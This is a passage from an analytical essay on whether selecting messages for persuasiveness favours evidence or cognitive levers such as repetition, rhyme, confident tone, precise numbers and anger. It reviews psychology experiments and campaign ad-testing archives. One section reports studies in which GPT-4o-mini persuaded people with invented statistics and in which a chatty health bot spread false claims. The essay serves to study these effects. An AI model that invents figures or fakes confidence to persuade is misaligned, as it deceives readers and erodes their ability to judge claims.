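Coppock uses "information" to mean facts and arguments meant to move an attitude in a given direction, which is much broader than evidence. Paul's article, for example, calls the tax authority a "rogue agency", and Coppock describes the article as "a little punchy" and short of strong evidence for its claims. The experiment shows that the whole article moved readers, but it can't separate the effect of the fairness argument from that of the insults.

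Five political scientists discussed the book in Coppock's *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), and several pressed on this point. Diana Mutz recalled old studies in which longer messages persuaded more than shorter ones that said the same things, and asked how much the specific information matters. She also complained that most survey experiments never check whether participants believed what they read. Andrew Little asked whether there is any rational benchmark for an attitude. A reader's belief about a cure rate can be too high or too low, but it is much less clear how far an article on fairness should move someone's support for a flat tax. Without such a benchmark, nobody can show whether readers of Paul's article moved too far or the right amount.

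### Biased or merely suspicious

The cause is just as hard to identify when groups move by different amounts. If the doubtful reader of the charity's report had gone only from 20% to 21.6%, the cause could be motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence so as to reach a conclusion one already wants. The reader may not want to give, and so may discount a good report. But the reader may also sincerely believe that charities publish favourable reports almost regardless of whether the programme works, with probability 0.99 if it does and 0.90 if it doesn't. The report is then only 1.1 times as likely if the programme works, and Bayes' rule gives 21.6%.

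Political scientists call this problem observational equivalence, because the two explanations predict the same observations. Druckman and McGrath raised it in 2019 about research on climate opinion, where people who want to be accurate may still disagree about which evidence is credible. Little and Nunnari (2025) add in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* that the starting belief is ambiguous too. Someone who thinks a claim is 20% likely because of past experience will respond to a new report in much the same way as someone who thinks so out of wishful thinking. Williams (2023) defends the view that party loyalty distorts how people process political information in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, so the dispute remains unsettled.

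Some experiments use evidence with a known correct response. In the classic experiments, which Coppock describes, participants see balls drawn from one of two urns, one mostly blue and the other mostly red, and estimate which urn it is. They adjust their estimates too little. In a newer design that Little and Nunnari describe, participants name a figure that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and then receive a message that the truth is higher or lower. Because participants consider both messages equally likely, the message's direction is no evidence of whether the source is reliable. They still trusted the source more when the message favoured what they wanted to believe. *Bayesian or biased?* compared political beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark and found that more analytical thinkers ended up closer to it. These results suggest that people follow evidence imperfectly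 and make errors that a persuader might exploit.

To test how people update from ordinary political information, Little and Nunnari varied the order in which people received it. Someone who follows Bayes' rule should reach the same final belief regardless of the order of the facts. In their first experiment, participants learned that politicians from one party or the other had endorsed a ballot proposal, either before or after reading reasons for or against it. If party loyalty had biased how participants read those reasons, the endorsement should have mattered more when it came first, but it did not.

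In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposal. When they learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued against. When they knew their side before reading, the difference was nearly 12%. A campaign could use this effect by asking readers to make its case before showing them the facts. The facts could all be true and the same for every reader, so a logical check would not detect the tactic.

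The equivalence can also make a legitimate technique look like exploiting a bias. *Change My View* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia) argues that people who share evidence may still disagree because they weigh it with different background assumptions, and that effective persuasion brings those assumptions closer together. The paper reports support from 3,051 debates on a web forum where people invite others to change their minds. A paragraph about the charity's independent auditors adds no new information about eye disease, but it could rightly persuade the doubtful reader to give the report more weight. An unearned air of authority could have the same effect, so an experimenter would have to know whether the auditors were real to tell the two apart.

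### Policies, people and groups

Coppock limits his claim to attitudes about policies. In his hypothetical example, a left-leaning person hears an uncle argue for a border wall at Thanksgiving dinner. On 100-point scales, the argument lowers the person's support for the wall from 2 to 1, raises their support for other border security spending from 20 to 25, and lowers their liking for the uncle from 90 to 8. Coppock thinks writers who say that people "reject" evidence have often observed only dislike of the evidence or of whoever presented it.

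The uncle's speech would do well if a campaign tested it by measuring support for border spending, but badly if the campaign measured liking for the speaker. Little and Nunnari's participants rated reasons as more persuasive when the reasons agreed with what they already thought, so a campaign that selected messages by how persuasive people rated them would partly favour messages that tell readers they are right.

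The drop in support for the wall comes from what Coppock calls a group cue, a signal about which kinds of people hold a view. He excludes these cues because they can push groups in opposite directions. For example, news that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. Among the critics, Eunji Kim thought most persuasive political messages now contain such cues, and John Sides pointed to issues on which the parties have moved apart for years. James Druckman replied that a message's content can still matter when party cues are present.

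Cues can also be stronger than arguments. In Little and Nunnari's first experiment, an endorsement from the participant's own party moved voting intentions more than twice as much as a supporting reason did. A campaign free to use either would therefore tend to select endorsements, at least when writing to its own side. That alone would not show that the campaign was exploiting a bias, because someone who thinks their party usually backs good policies has a reason to follow it. But it does mean that parallel responses to policy arguments are a poor guide to which messages would be selected when party labels, flattery and insults are also options.

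### Averages and winners

Even if people respond to most messages by learning from them, selecting the most persuasive messages may favour something else. Most of the experiments behind *Persuasion in Parallel* compare people who saw a message with people who saw none, whereas message testing compares messages with one another. What makes the average message work may be the same in all of them, in which case it wouldn't explain why some work better than others.

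Suppose the charity writes twenty appeals from one fact sheet. The facts move readers by 4 points in every version. The wording adds nothing on average, but it adds 1.5 points in the best version. A researcher who compared the average appeal with no appeal would correctly conclude that persuasion works through information. Even in the best version, the facts account for 4 of the 5.5 points, or 73%. But the best version's lead over the average appeal comes entirely from wording, because selection acts only on what differs between drafts, as in the earlier model of evidence and levers.

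The small effects in these experiments don't limit how persuasive an optimized message could be, because the messages came from newspapers, campaigns and researchers, and nobody had searched thousands of versions for the strongest. The similarity between groups is more informative about selection, because it suggests that an appeal that wins with one audience will often do well with others. That helps a charity equally whether its winning appeal has better evidence or exploits a bias more effectively.

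The ten-day follow-ups did not test whether the effect of a catchy phrase fades faster than the effect of a fact. If it does, a charity could shift selection towards evidence by waiting ten days before scoring its appeals. To find out, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same facts, add the phrase for only one group, and question both groups twice.

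## Laboratory studies of fluency, confident tone and precise numbers

Psychologists have run many experiments close to that design, though they usually question people only once. They keep a claim the same and change how easy it is to understand, how sure the speaker sounds, or how exact the numbers are. Because each of these features can be evidence about the claim, an effect on belief doesn't show how large people's error is.

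### Fluency and repetition

*Fluency* is the ease with which someone takes in information. People tend to judge a claim as more likely to be true when it is easy to take in. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, a coherent argument is easier to follow and may deserve more belief. Text in a clearer colour is also easier to read, but the colour has no bearing on whether the claim is true. People notice the ease more than its source, so they find the claim more credible in both cases.

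Most research on fluency uses repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, gave students 60 plausible statements and asked how confident they felt that each one was true or false. Few students would have known the answers. They gave ratings three times, two weeks apart, and some of the statements appeared every time. Students became more confident that the repeated statements were true, whether or not they were, but not that the others were.

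People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some with little or no effect went unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimate that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. In studies where the final ratings came more than a week later, the estimate was 0.25. So a charity that waited ten days before scoring its appeals might still be influenced by a familiar phrase.

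The effect depends heavily on what people do when they first encounter a claim. The estimate is 0.47 if they only read or hear it, but if they have to judge whether it is true, the estimate is 0.10, which could be due to chance. The effect is also smaller for news headlines, at 0.17, perhaps because headlines make readers more cautious. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference.

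Using fluency as a clue to truth can be reasonable. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that the two often go together in everyday life, so people learn to associate them. Hearing a claim from three independent witnesses, for example, is better evidence than hearing it from one. But when Hassan and Barber showed people the same trivia statements up to 27 times, belief rose with the number of repetitions even though no new source had confirmed the statements. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment in which the effect reversed after participants had learned to associate fluency with falsehood, so people can adjust the rule when it stops working. Knowing the subject offers less protection, since repetition made climate-sceptical claims more believable even to people who accepted climate science.

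Rhyme is a clearer case, because it is hard to see how it could be evidence of anything. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999), in *The Keats heuristic*, collected 30 obscure rhyming sayings and made two non-rhyming versions of each by replacing one word with a synonym. "Woes unite foes", for example, became "Woes unite enemies" or "Misfortunes unite foes". Sixty students each read ten sayings in their original form and twenty in an altered one, and rated from 1 to 9 how accurately they described human behaviour. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38 and the two altered versions 5.15 and 5.33. All 60 students said that rhyming sayings were no more accurate than others.

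Some of the substitutions changed more than the rhyme. "Great spenders are bad lenders" became "Great spenders are bad loaners", which is awkward, and "Variety prevents satiety" became "Variety prevents complacency", arguably a different claim. The students found all the versions about equally easy to understand, so confusion can't explain the result, but clumsy wording might explain part of it. In a follow-up by the same researchers, *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), rhyme's advantage shrank when participants were cautioned to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning.

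### Confident tone

A listener who can't check a claim can still notice how sure the speaker sounds. The *confidence heuristic* is the rule of thumb that a more confident speaker probably knows more. It works if people are usually more confident when they know more. For example, two friends who both want to find the right road do well to follow whoever is surer of the way.

Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested the heuristic on pairs of people who conferred before answering, when only one partner had strong evidence. The results supported it across different kinds of material and ways of communicating. The partner with strong evidence typically suggested an answer first, and Pulford and colleagues think speaking first may be the main persuasive cue. Because the confidence in these conversations came from real differences in knowledge, the results help explain why people trust confidence,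 but they don't show how much a speaker gains by faking it.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports experiments in which people's reactions to a confident forecaster varied with their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose tempting first answer is wrong. People who did poorly on the test took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to allow for certainty. Forecasters who made several predictions could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence and varying it more from one prediction to the next.

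A charity that tests "we are certain" on a mixed audience may therefore get a result that depends mostly on who took part. Selection could also favour a tone that looks more careful, with "certain" in one paragraph and "fairly sure" in the next. If the writer chose that mix because it tested well, it is as much a persuasion tactic as constant certainty, but a researcher who counted only confident phrases would miss it.

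Confidence can hurt a speaker's credibility when the speaker turns out to be wrong. According to *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, people reward forecasters for being certain when they are right and punish them for it when they are wrong. In InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer said that some research in legal psychology suggests people become more sceptical of someone who was confident and wrong, but that nobody had studied this among investors.

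This penalty restrains a speaker only if listeners discover the error and encounter the same speaker again. A test that measures attitudes right after reading captures the benefit of sounding sure but not the later penalty. Jones and Bergen add that language models don't face the social and reputational consequences that usually discourage people from deceiving others. A charity that publishes a model's text under its own name still has a reputation to lose, but an anonymous account has much less to lose.

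### Precise numbers

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, told 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks". The students then marked the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The gap between those dates averaged 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks". Students treated the same length of time as a more reliable estimate when it was given in finer units.

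Zhang and Schwarz explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that speakers give as much detail as their knowledge supports and the listener needs. A builder who says "52 weeks" seems to have worked out a schedule. In later experiments in the paper, the effect disappeared when participants had reason to think the speaker was ignorant or untrustworthy.

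Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, found that the effect of a precise number also depends on its source. They gave 112 online participants the retail price of a DVD drive and asked what the shop had paid for it. When the price came from a retailer, participants guessed $8.20 below a price of $30 but only $4.70 below a price of $29.75. The difference was 0.82 standard deviations, which is large, but the estimate is rough because each group had fewer than 30 people. When a computer program had supposedly averaged prices from several shops, participants guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, a difference that could easily be chance.

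The detail also had to be relevant to affect people's estimates. In another experiment, participants learned the shooting percentage of the basketball player ranked fifth in the league and estimated that of a lower-ranked player. They guessed 47.3% for the player ranked eighth when told "50.2%" and 41.0% when told "50%". For the player ranked 108th, the extra decimal place made no detectable difference.

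People also place more trust in advisers who give precise numbers. In a study by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, participants saw audience members' price suggestions, such as "$60" or "$63", and chose who should advise them in later rounds. They preferred people who had given more precise estimates, InvestmentNews reports. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that a charlatan could use false precision to appear expert.

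Choosing the adviser who said "$63" may still be sensible. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, the more precise ones tended to be more accurate. Precision also gave information about accuracy that people's confidence ratings did not. This preference becomes a problem when a writer picks an exact figure for its effect, or when readers value precision more than accuracy. Zhang and Schwarz describe an older experiment in which the true value was $22.5 billion. In it, 80% of participants preferred the estimate "$18–$20 billion" to "$20–40 billion", although only the wider range contained the true value.

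A logical check would pass both "52 weeks" and "a year", because both are true, and leave the choice to the persuasion metric.

In a 2015 meta-analysis, *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention*, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. A charity that scores its drafts by attitude change may therefore end up with more statistics in its appeals than one that scores them by readers' intention to donate. These results don't show which kind of appeal gives better reasons, since statistics can be misleading and a single case is sometimes informative.

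### Trust in language models' answers

Language models can produce long, confident explanations whether or not their answers are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers that GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o gave to exam and trivia questions, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct.

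When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In randomly chosen pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one got the higher rating 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the correct answer 75% to 78% of the time.

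In a second experiment, the models began their answers with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and added a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants trusted answers more when the wording was surer or the explanation was longer, but longer explanations didn't help them judge accuracy. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference small enough to be chance. A detailed explanation looks like evidence, and readers would normally be right to give it some weight. Here the detail increased trust equally in good and bad answers, so the length of a message is a poor guide to how much evidence it contains.

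Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed the ratings, keeping only cases in which the confidence of the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer. In these cases, participants' trust tracked the model's accuracy more closely. Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, perhaps because few of them knew enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

The instruction to sound unsure sometimes changed the content as well as the tone. In a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together, the unsure version gave a bad reason for doubt, that the carts might be moving in different directions. The answers with no explanation avoid this problem because they differ only in stated confidence.

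A conversational style can have a similar effect. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try a health assistant that gave false information in either a more conversational or a less conversational style. Participants found the more conversational version more credible. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, according to Liao in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

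Liao and Sundar think a conversational style makes people less likely to see the assistant as a machine that can't make subjective judgments. In Zhang and Schwarz's experiment, precise numbers had no extra influence when they came from a price-checking program. If people treat a chatbot more like a person, its precise numbers may influence them as a person's would, though neither experiment tested this.

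The health assistant was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether its style made people worse at separating true claims from false ones or more trusting of everything. Some participants had a button for checking the information. Trust fell only among those who pressed it, and a small warning icon did not reduce trust. People who chose to press the button may have been more sceptical to begin with, but that explanation is less likely for another group, who had to press it before continuing.

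In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tested whether a model could persuade people with fabricated statistics. Thirty-three participants each had four short debates with GPT-4o-mini and read two written arguments, on topics such as whether internet access should be a basic human right. Before and after each debate or argument, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement.

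| Method | Average shift towards the side argued | Share who shifted that way |
|---|---|---|
| Debate with no special tactic | 0.78 points | 42.7% |
| Debate with statistics, invented if necessary | 0.82 points | 43.5% |
| Debate tailored to the participant | 0.48 points | 34.0% |
| Debate with both tactics | 1.15 points | 51.0% |
| Argument written by a person | 0.83 points | 32.1% |
| Argument written by the model | 0.72 points | 45.9% |

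Each average has a margin of error of about ±0.45 points, so the study can't establish that any method beat the others. The statistics alone had almost no extra effect. In one debate, a participant supported rules requiring companies to report their effect on the climate, and the model replied with figures on what the rules would cost those companies. As with the basketball player ranked 108th, an exact number did little when it wasn't relevant to the person's question.

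The combined method did best, but it also had three copies of the model discuss each reply in private before sending it, and that planning could explain the higher score. The experiment included no debates limited to real statistics, so it can't show whether invented ones helped.

### Stronger arguments and cheaper wording

Repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, and Coppock puts the effect of a typical persuasive message at 0.1. These figures aren't directly comparable, because most of the repetition studies use trivia that participants have no view on, while Coppock measured attitudes to familiar political issues. A fair comparison of repetition with good arguments would test both on the same people and the same claims.

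Some of the repetition studies allow a rough version of that comparison because they also gave participants reasons to disbelieve a claim. Ye and colleagues estimate that repetition raised ratings by 0.43 standard deviations when participants had no sign of whether a statement was true. Repeated statements scored 0.73 standard deviations below new ones when participants learned that the source was unreliable, and 1.12 below when they learned at the end of the first session that the statement was false. These last two figures rest on only 16 and 7 estimates respectively, and an experimenter's word is a stronger reason to disbelieve a claim than most arguments provide. Still, people did not favor familiar claims once they had a clear reason to reject them, although simply labeling a claim as false had no reliable effect.

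In the tailored debates, Timm and colleagues noticed that the model used much of its reply to sympathize with participants and restate their opinions, which left less room for facts. They suggest this is one reason those debates did worse. Earlier studies they review found that people considered facts and ideas more persuasive than the other techniques examined.

Adding a confident tone or precise numbers to a message takes almost no effort. To get better evidence for an eye treatment, a charity has to run a trial or find one that somebody else has run, but it can write "we are certain" in a few seconds, whether or not the treatment works. A language model needs only another line in its instructions. Timm and colleagues found it straightforward to get realistic statistics with false sources from GPT-4o-mini, and their most elaborate debates cost less than half a cent each.

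A language model can also produce facts easily. Jones and Bergen note that models learn from an enormous range of text and may supply persuasive facts that few people have heard. But a model can keep adding confident phrases about a treatment even if it runs out of relevant facts, or if the treatment doesn't work and the best facts count against it.

A laboratory experiment can show that a feature of a message makes it more persuasive, but selecting the most persuasive drafts may still not favor that feature. The feature may be absent from every draft, equally present in all of them, or too weak in its effect for an ordinary test to detect. Suppose two charity appeals are identical except that one has a rhyming slogan, which adds half a point on a 100-point attitude scale. If 600 people read each appeal and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the rhyming version will score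 higher in about 64% of tests, and the charity will discard it in the other 36%. With 60,000 readers for each appeal, the rhyming version would win almost every time.

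## Archives of tested messages: emotion against information

Campaigns usually test finished adverts that differ in many ways at once, rather than a single feature such as a rhyme or a decimal place. An archive of these tests can show which kinds of advert tend to persuade best. If emotion generally persuades better than information, emotional adverts should outperform informational ones consistently across elections.

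People who write persuasive messages seem to expect emotional language to work. Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2018), in *Persuasion, Emotion, and Language*, report that people use more emotional language when they intend to persuade, and suggest that they do so because they have learned to associate emotion with persuasion, even where an emotional appeal may not be the best choice. A campaign can test its drafts to find out whether emotional language makes them more persuasive.

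### A complete archive of campaign tests

In 2018 and 2020, dozens of Democratic and other left-leaning organisations hired the technology company Swayable to test video adverts before they ran. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed every Swayable test of a video meant to help a Democratic candidate or hurt a Republican one. These 146 experiments tested 617 adverts from 51 campaigns on more than 500,000 respondents. The campaigns could not choose which results the researchers used, so the archive includes the adverts that failed.

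In each experiment, Swayable randomly assigned online respondents to watch one of the adverts or a placebo, such as a public service announcement about texting while driving. Respondents then rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate or how favourably they viewed one, and the researchers converted the answers to a 100-point scale.

The average advert moved vote choice by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Measured effects differ partly by chance, so Hewitt and colleagues also estimated how much the true effects differed. The standard deviations were 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points, respectively. (The article gives the first as 1.5, which *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects.) The 0.5 estimate is uncertain because its 95% interval reaches down to zero. Overall, an advert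 could easily be 50% more effective than the average one, or 50% less.

The campaigns selected only weakly among adverts. The average experiment compared about four adverts, and the largest compared twelve. Among adverts in the same experiment, the standard deviation of true effects was 1.26 points in 2018 and 0.33 in the presidential race. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of four adverts without measurement error would have gained about 1.3 points over the average advert in 2018 and 0.3 in the presidential race.

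Even gains of that size are worth paying for. Hewitt and colleagues ran simulations of a typical Senate campaign and found that it should spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on making and testing alternative adverts.

### Anger, tone and facts

Student assistants watched the adverts and coded their features, with three ratings per video in 2018 and two in 2020. The researchers then estimated how an advert's effect varied with each feature. The study's *Dataverse Appendix* (2024) gives these estimates for vote choice, in points, with standard errors in brackets:

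| Feature | 2018 | 2020, below the presidency | 2020, presidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.0 (1.0) | 0.4 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| Enthusiasm | −0.3 (1.2) | 0.0 (0.3) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Positive tone, compared with negative | −1.4 (0.9) | 0.2 (0.3) | 0.3 (0.1) |
| Contrasting tone, compared with negative | 0.6 (1.0) | −0.5 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.2) |
| Facts about a candidate | 1.4 (0.9) | 1.0 (0.4) | −0.2 (0.2) |
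| Facts about policy | 0.2 (0.9) | −0.2 (0.4) | 0.5 (0.2) |
| New fact, among adverts with facts | −1.0 (0.8) | 0.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (0.1) |
| Cited fact, among adverts with facts | −0.5 (0.7) | 0.1 (0.3) | −0.2 (0.1) |
| Pushiness | not coded | 0.2 (0.2) | 0.2 (0.1) |

The evidence on anger supports the bias-exploitation thesis less strongly than the 2018 result alone suggests. Angry adverts did 3.0 points better than others that year, which is more than the effect of an average advert. In 2020 the advantage was 0.4 points in one set of races and 0.2 in the other, and either could be due to chance.

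The 2018 result also shrinks when the model includes fifteen features at once. The estimate for anger falls to 1.0 point, with a standard error of 1.2, while adverts that focused on issues or explicitly asked for a vote still have advantages of 2.3 and 2.0 points respectively. Some of anger's apparent effect may come from other features of angry adverts. For example, an advert about a politician who voted to cut people's health cover could make viewers angry by telling them something relevant.

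Negativity did not reliably make adverts more persuasive either. Positive adverts did worse than negative ones in 2018, though that could be chance, and slightly better in the 2020 presidential race. In the other 2020 races, positive adverts did 1.2 points worse than negative ones on favourability but about the same on vote choice.

Facts about candidates helped in the smaller 2020 races and probably in 2018, but not in the presidential race, where facts about policy did better. One explanation is that people respond to information they lack, and most voters already knew a great deal about the presidential candidates. The results for new facts don't fit this explanation well. If anything, adverts with new facts did worse in 2018, and new facts made almost no difference in the presidential race.

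Pushiness, meaning how forcefully an advert tells viewers what to think or do, was the only feature consistently associated with how well adverts worked. Pushier adverts did better on favourability in both sets of 2020 races, though not clearly on vote choice. Some campaigners had worried that pushy adverts would put voters off. A forceful instruction adds no evidence, but it may make the advert's point clearer.

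Hewitt and colleagues emphasise the inconsistency. Only one of the 39 effects they compared, that of pushiness on favourability, was statistically significant and in the same direction in every set of races. But about 30 of the 166 estimates in their full chart are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about eight. Many features overlap, so these results aren't independent, but it seems likely that features do matter within an election and that the important ones change between elections. The researchers suggest that an advert's effect depends on current events and on what voters have just heard from the other side.

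The archive is better at ruling out large, dependable advantages than small ones. In the presidential race, the estimate for anger is compatible with an advantage of about half a point. An advantage that small would still exceed the standard deviation of all the adverts' true effects in that race.

### Attack adverts in 2016

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports an earlier series of experiments, which tested 49 adverts on 34,000 people over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. The weekly experiments all had the same design, in which participants watched campaign adverts or a car insurance advert and then answered the same questions. The average campaign advert moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which could be chance, and favourability by 0.05 on a five-point scale.

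Coppock and colleagues conclude that attack and promotional adverts worked about equally well. Their data support this well for favourability, where the difference was 0.02 scale points with a standard error of 0.05. On vote choice, attack adverts did 2.8 points better, with a standard error of 1.6. The true difference could be zero or nearly 6 points, so the experiments don't establish whether attack adverts win more votes.

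Selective publication could produce a false rule about emotion. Only four of the 59 estimates for favourability were statistically significant, one positive and three negative. If journals had published only those four, theorists could have looked for whatever made those adverts special, even though all 59 estimates varied hardly more than they would by chance. The Swayable archive avoids this problem because it includes every test.

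### Fear, stories and other choices

Meta-analyses of fear appeals cover far more topics than election adverts do, but not all of them isolate the effect of fear, which is what matters for selection. Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments that compared a frightening message with a milder one and experiments that compared it with no message. Only the comparison with a milder message shows whether the fear itself helps.

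*Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?*, from Utrecht University, describes a review by Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken that combined 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants. The review covered 30 choices a writer might face, such as using more or less fear, telling a story or citing statistics, and attacking an opponent or promoting a candidate. On average, the better option had only a small advantage, typically a correlation of about 0.10 between the choice and persuasion, equivalent to a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

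The advantage also varied widely between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals, which give the range where the result of a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time. These intervals generally included negative values, so the option that was better on average could still do worse in a new study. For example, if fear adds 0.2 standard deviations on average, and its true advantage varies between campaigns with a standard deviation of 0.3, the frightening version would be the worse choice in about a quarter of campaigns. Repeated selection would still produce more frightening winners, because fear would be the better choice in most campaigns.

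Some of the best evidence that emotional messages work better than informational ones comes from commercial advertising. According to *Advertising appeals effectiveness* (2021), two meta-analyses by Hornik and colleagues found that consumers respond more favourably to emotional appeals than to rational ones. This may not apply to politics or charity, because advertisers often have few good reasons to offer for choosing a particular soft drink, and because people can respond favourably to an advert without changing their beliefs.

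Megastudies test many messages at once on the same population, which makes comparing them fairer. Hewitt and colleagues cite one by Milkman and colleagues (2022), in which 22 messages promoting flu vaccination each had a positive effect of 1 to 3 percentage points. They also cite a collection of 4,964 experiments on website design, in which the average change had practically no effect and the standard deviation of effects was 0.043 standard units. In both cases, the best versions were hard to predict. Designers could therefore gain more by testing several changes and keeping the few that helped than by making one untested change.

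### Sound argument

Researchers have also asked whether good argument pays. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, took practices that theorists of argument recommend and looked up their effects in meta-analyses of persuasion experiments. The results were mostly encouraging:

| Practice | Studies | Correlation with persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the conclusion explicitly | 17 | 0.10 |
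| Making the conclusion more specific | 18 | 0.10 |
| Naming the sources of information | 13 | 0.07 |
| Setting out the supporting argument more fully | 18 | 0.14 |
| Refuting objections, compared with ignoring them | 42 | 0.08 |
| Mentioning objections without refuting them, compared with ignoring them | 65 | −0.05 |

If these averages hold in a given campaign, selection should favour drafts that argue openly and in full. Fuller arguments have the largest correlation in the table, which is consistent with the optimistic view that optimizing for persuasion need not select for exploiting biases.

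Not all of these practices provide evidence, though. An explicit conclusion tells readers what the writer wants them to believe without giving them a reason. A named source helps readers because they can check it, but it may also persuade those who never do. Experiments on naming sources mostly used reputable ones, so they don't show whether a poor source would persuade as well.

The last row shows that a writer who admits an objection they can't answer gives readers useful information but persuades them slightly less. Selecting for persuasion would therefore tend to remove such admissions, and a logical check that ignores omissions wouldn't restore them.

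O'Keefe also reviews experiments that vary how carefully people think about a message. Strong arguments generally persuade more than weak ones, and their advantage grows when people have a reason to pay attention, such as when the topic affects them. So the same pool of drafts could produce different winners depending on the test audience. If a charity pays people to skim appeals about a disease they have never heard of, strong arguments will have less of an advantage in the test than they would with readers who cared about the disease.

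O'Keefe notes that a persuader with weak arguments has a motive to discourage close reading. Selecting messages by their test scores could unintentionally have the same result, if the distracting version of a weak appeal scored higher. A later article, *Potential Conflicts between Normatively-Responsible Advocacy and Successful Social Influence* (2007), describes further findings that suggest responsible advocacy and successful persuasion may not be entirely compatible.

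### Different winners in different campaigns

These archives give little evidence that optimizing for persuasion leads to one type of appeal, such as fear or anger. They give no more evidence that it leads to facts, because the factual features in the Swayable archive were as inconsistent as the emotional ones.

But a feature of a message can matter in every campaign even if its average effect is zero. Suppose a party writes an angry and a calm version of an advert, both with the same facts. The angry version does a point better in one election and a point worse in the next. An analyst who pooled the two elections would find that anger has no effect on average. A party that tested both versions each time would run the angry one in the first election and the calm one in the second, and its choice of tone would gain it a point each time over the version it rejected.

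Evidence could produce the same pattern. A fact about a candidate's record may matter greatly in one race but already be well known in another, so selection would keep it only in the first. None of the archived tests varied the tone while holding the facts constant, so the results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The inconsistency counts against the middle version of the thesis, that selection reliably finds levers, at least for the coded features. If anger, fear or negativity were dependable levers of any size, the winning messages should have used them consistently. A looser version is still possible, in which winners usually rely on some lever but a different one each time. That would be harder to guard against, because a campaign that banned angry adverts after 2018 would have lost little persuasive power in 2020, and its tests could still have found another lever.

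### Crude labels and small pools

The coded features are only loosely related to evidence. An advert is coded as containing a fact whether it mentions a candidate's home town or a conviction for fraud, and the label for anger covers outrage at both real and invented scandals. The few facts that ought to change a vote could therefore have strong effects even if the results for "facts" as a whole are weak.

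Coders also disagreed about some features. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, individual ratings of pushiness scored 0.22, compared with over 0.8 for the race and gender of the main speaker. Noisy ratings make real associations harder to find, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the study's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that reliably coded features were also inconsistent between elections.

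Professionals made the adverts and may have discarded their crudest ideas before testing. The remaining adverts probably used many of the same techniques, which would leave little variation to select from. A language model that produced thousands of versions could include appeals that no agency would propose, and testing four polished adverts gives almost no information about how well the best of those appeals would do.

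Finally, respondents answered questions right after watching, and Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) note that the effects of political messages fade quickly. Their own field experiment with digital adverts, which people saw more than 1.1 million times, found only a small effect on Democratic vote share.

Hewitt and colleagues allow for this by assuming that all adverts lose the same proportion of their effect outside the survey, which would leave the ranking unchanged. They also reanalysed tests of policy adverts run twice, six months apart, and found that the adverts that did better the first time tended to do better the second. A winning advert will therefore probably win a repeat of the test, but it may not be the one that changes the most minds by election day.

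## Headlines and adverts selected by clicks

An online publisher can score a headline by counting clicks, without running a survey or paying respondents. The usual score is the *click-through rate*, the share of people shown a headline who click on it. In a headline A/B test, the website randomly shows each visitor one of several headlines for the same article, and the publisher keeps the one with the highest click-through rate.

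### Upworthy and the curiosity gap

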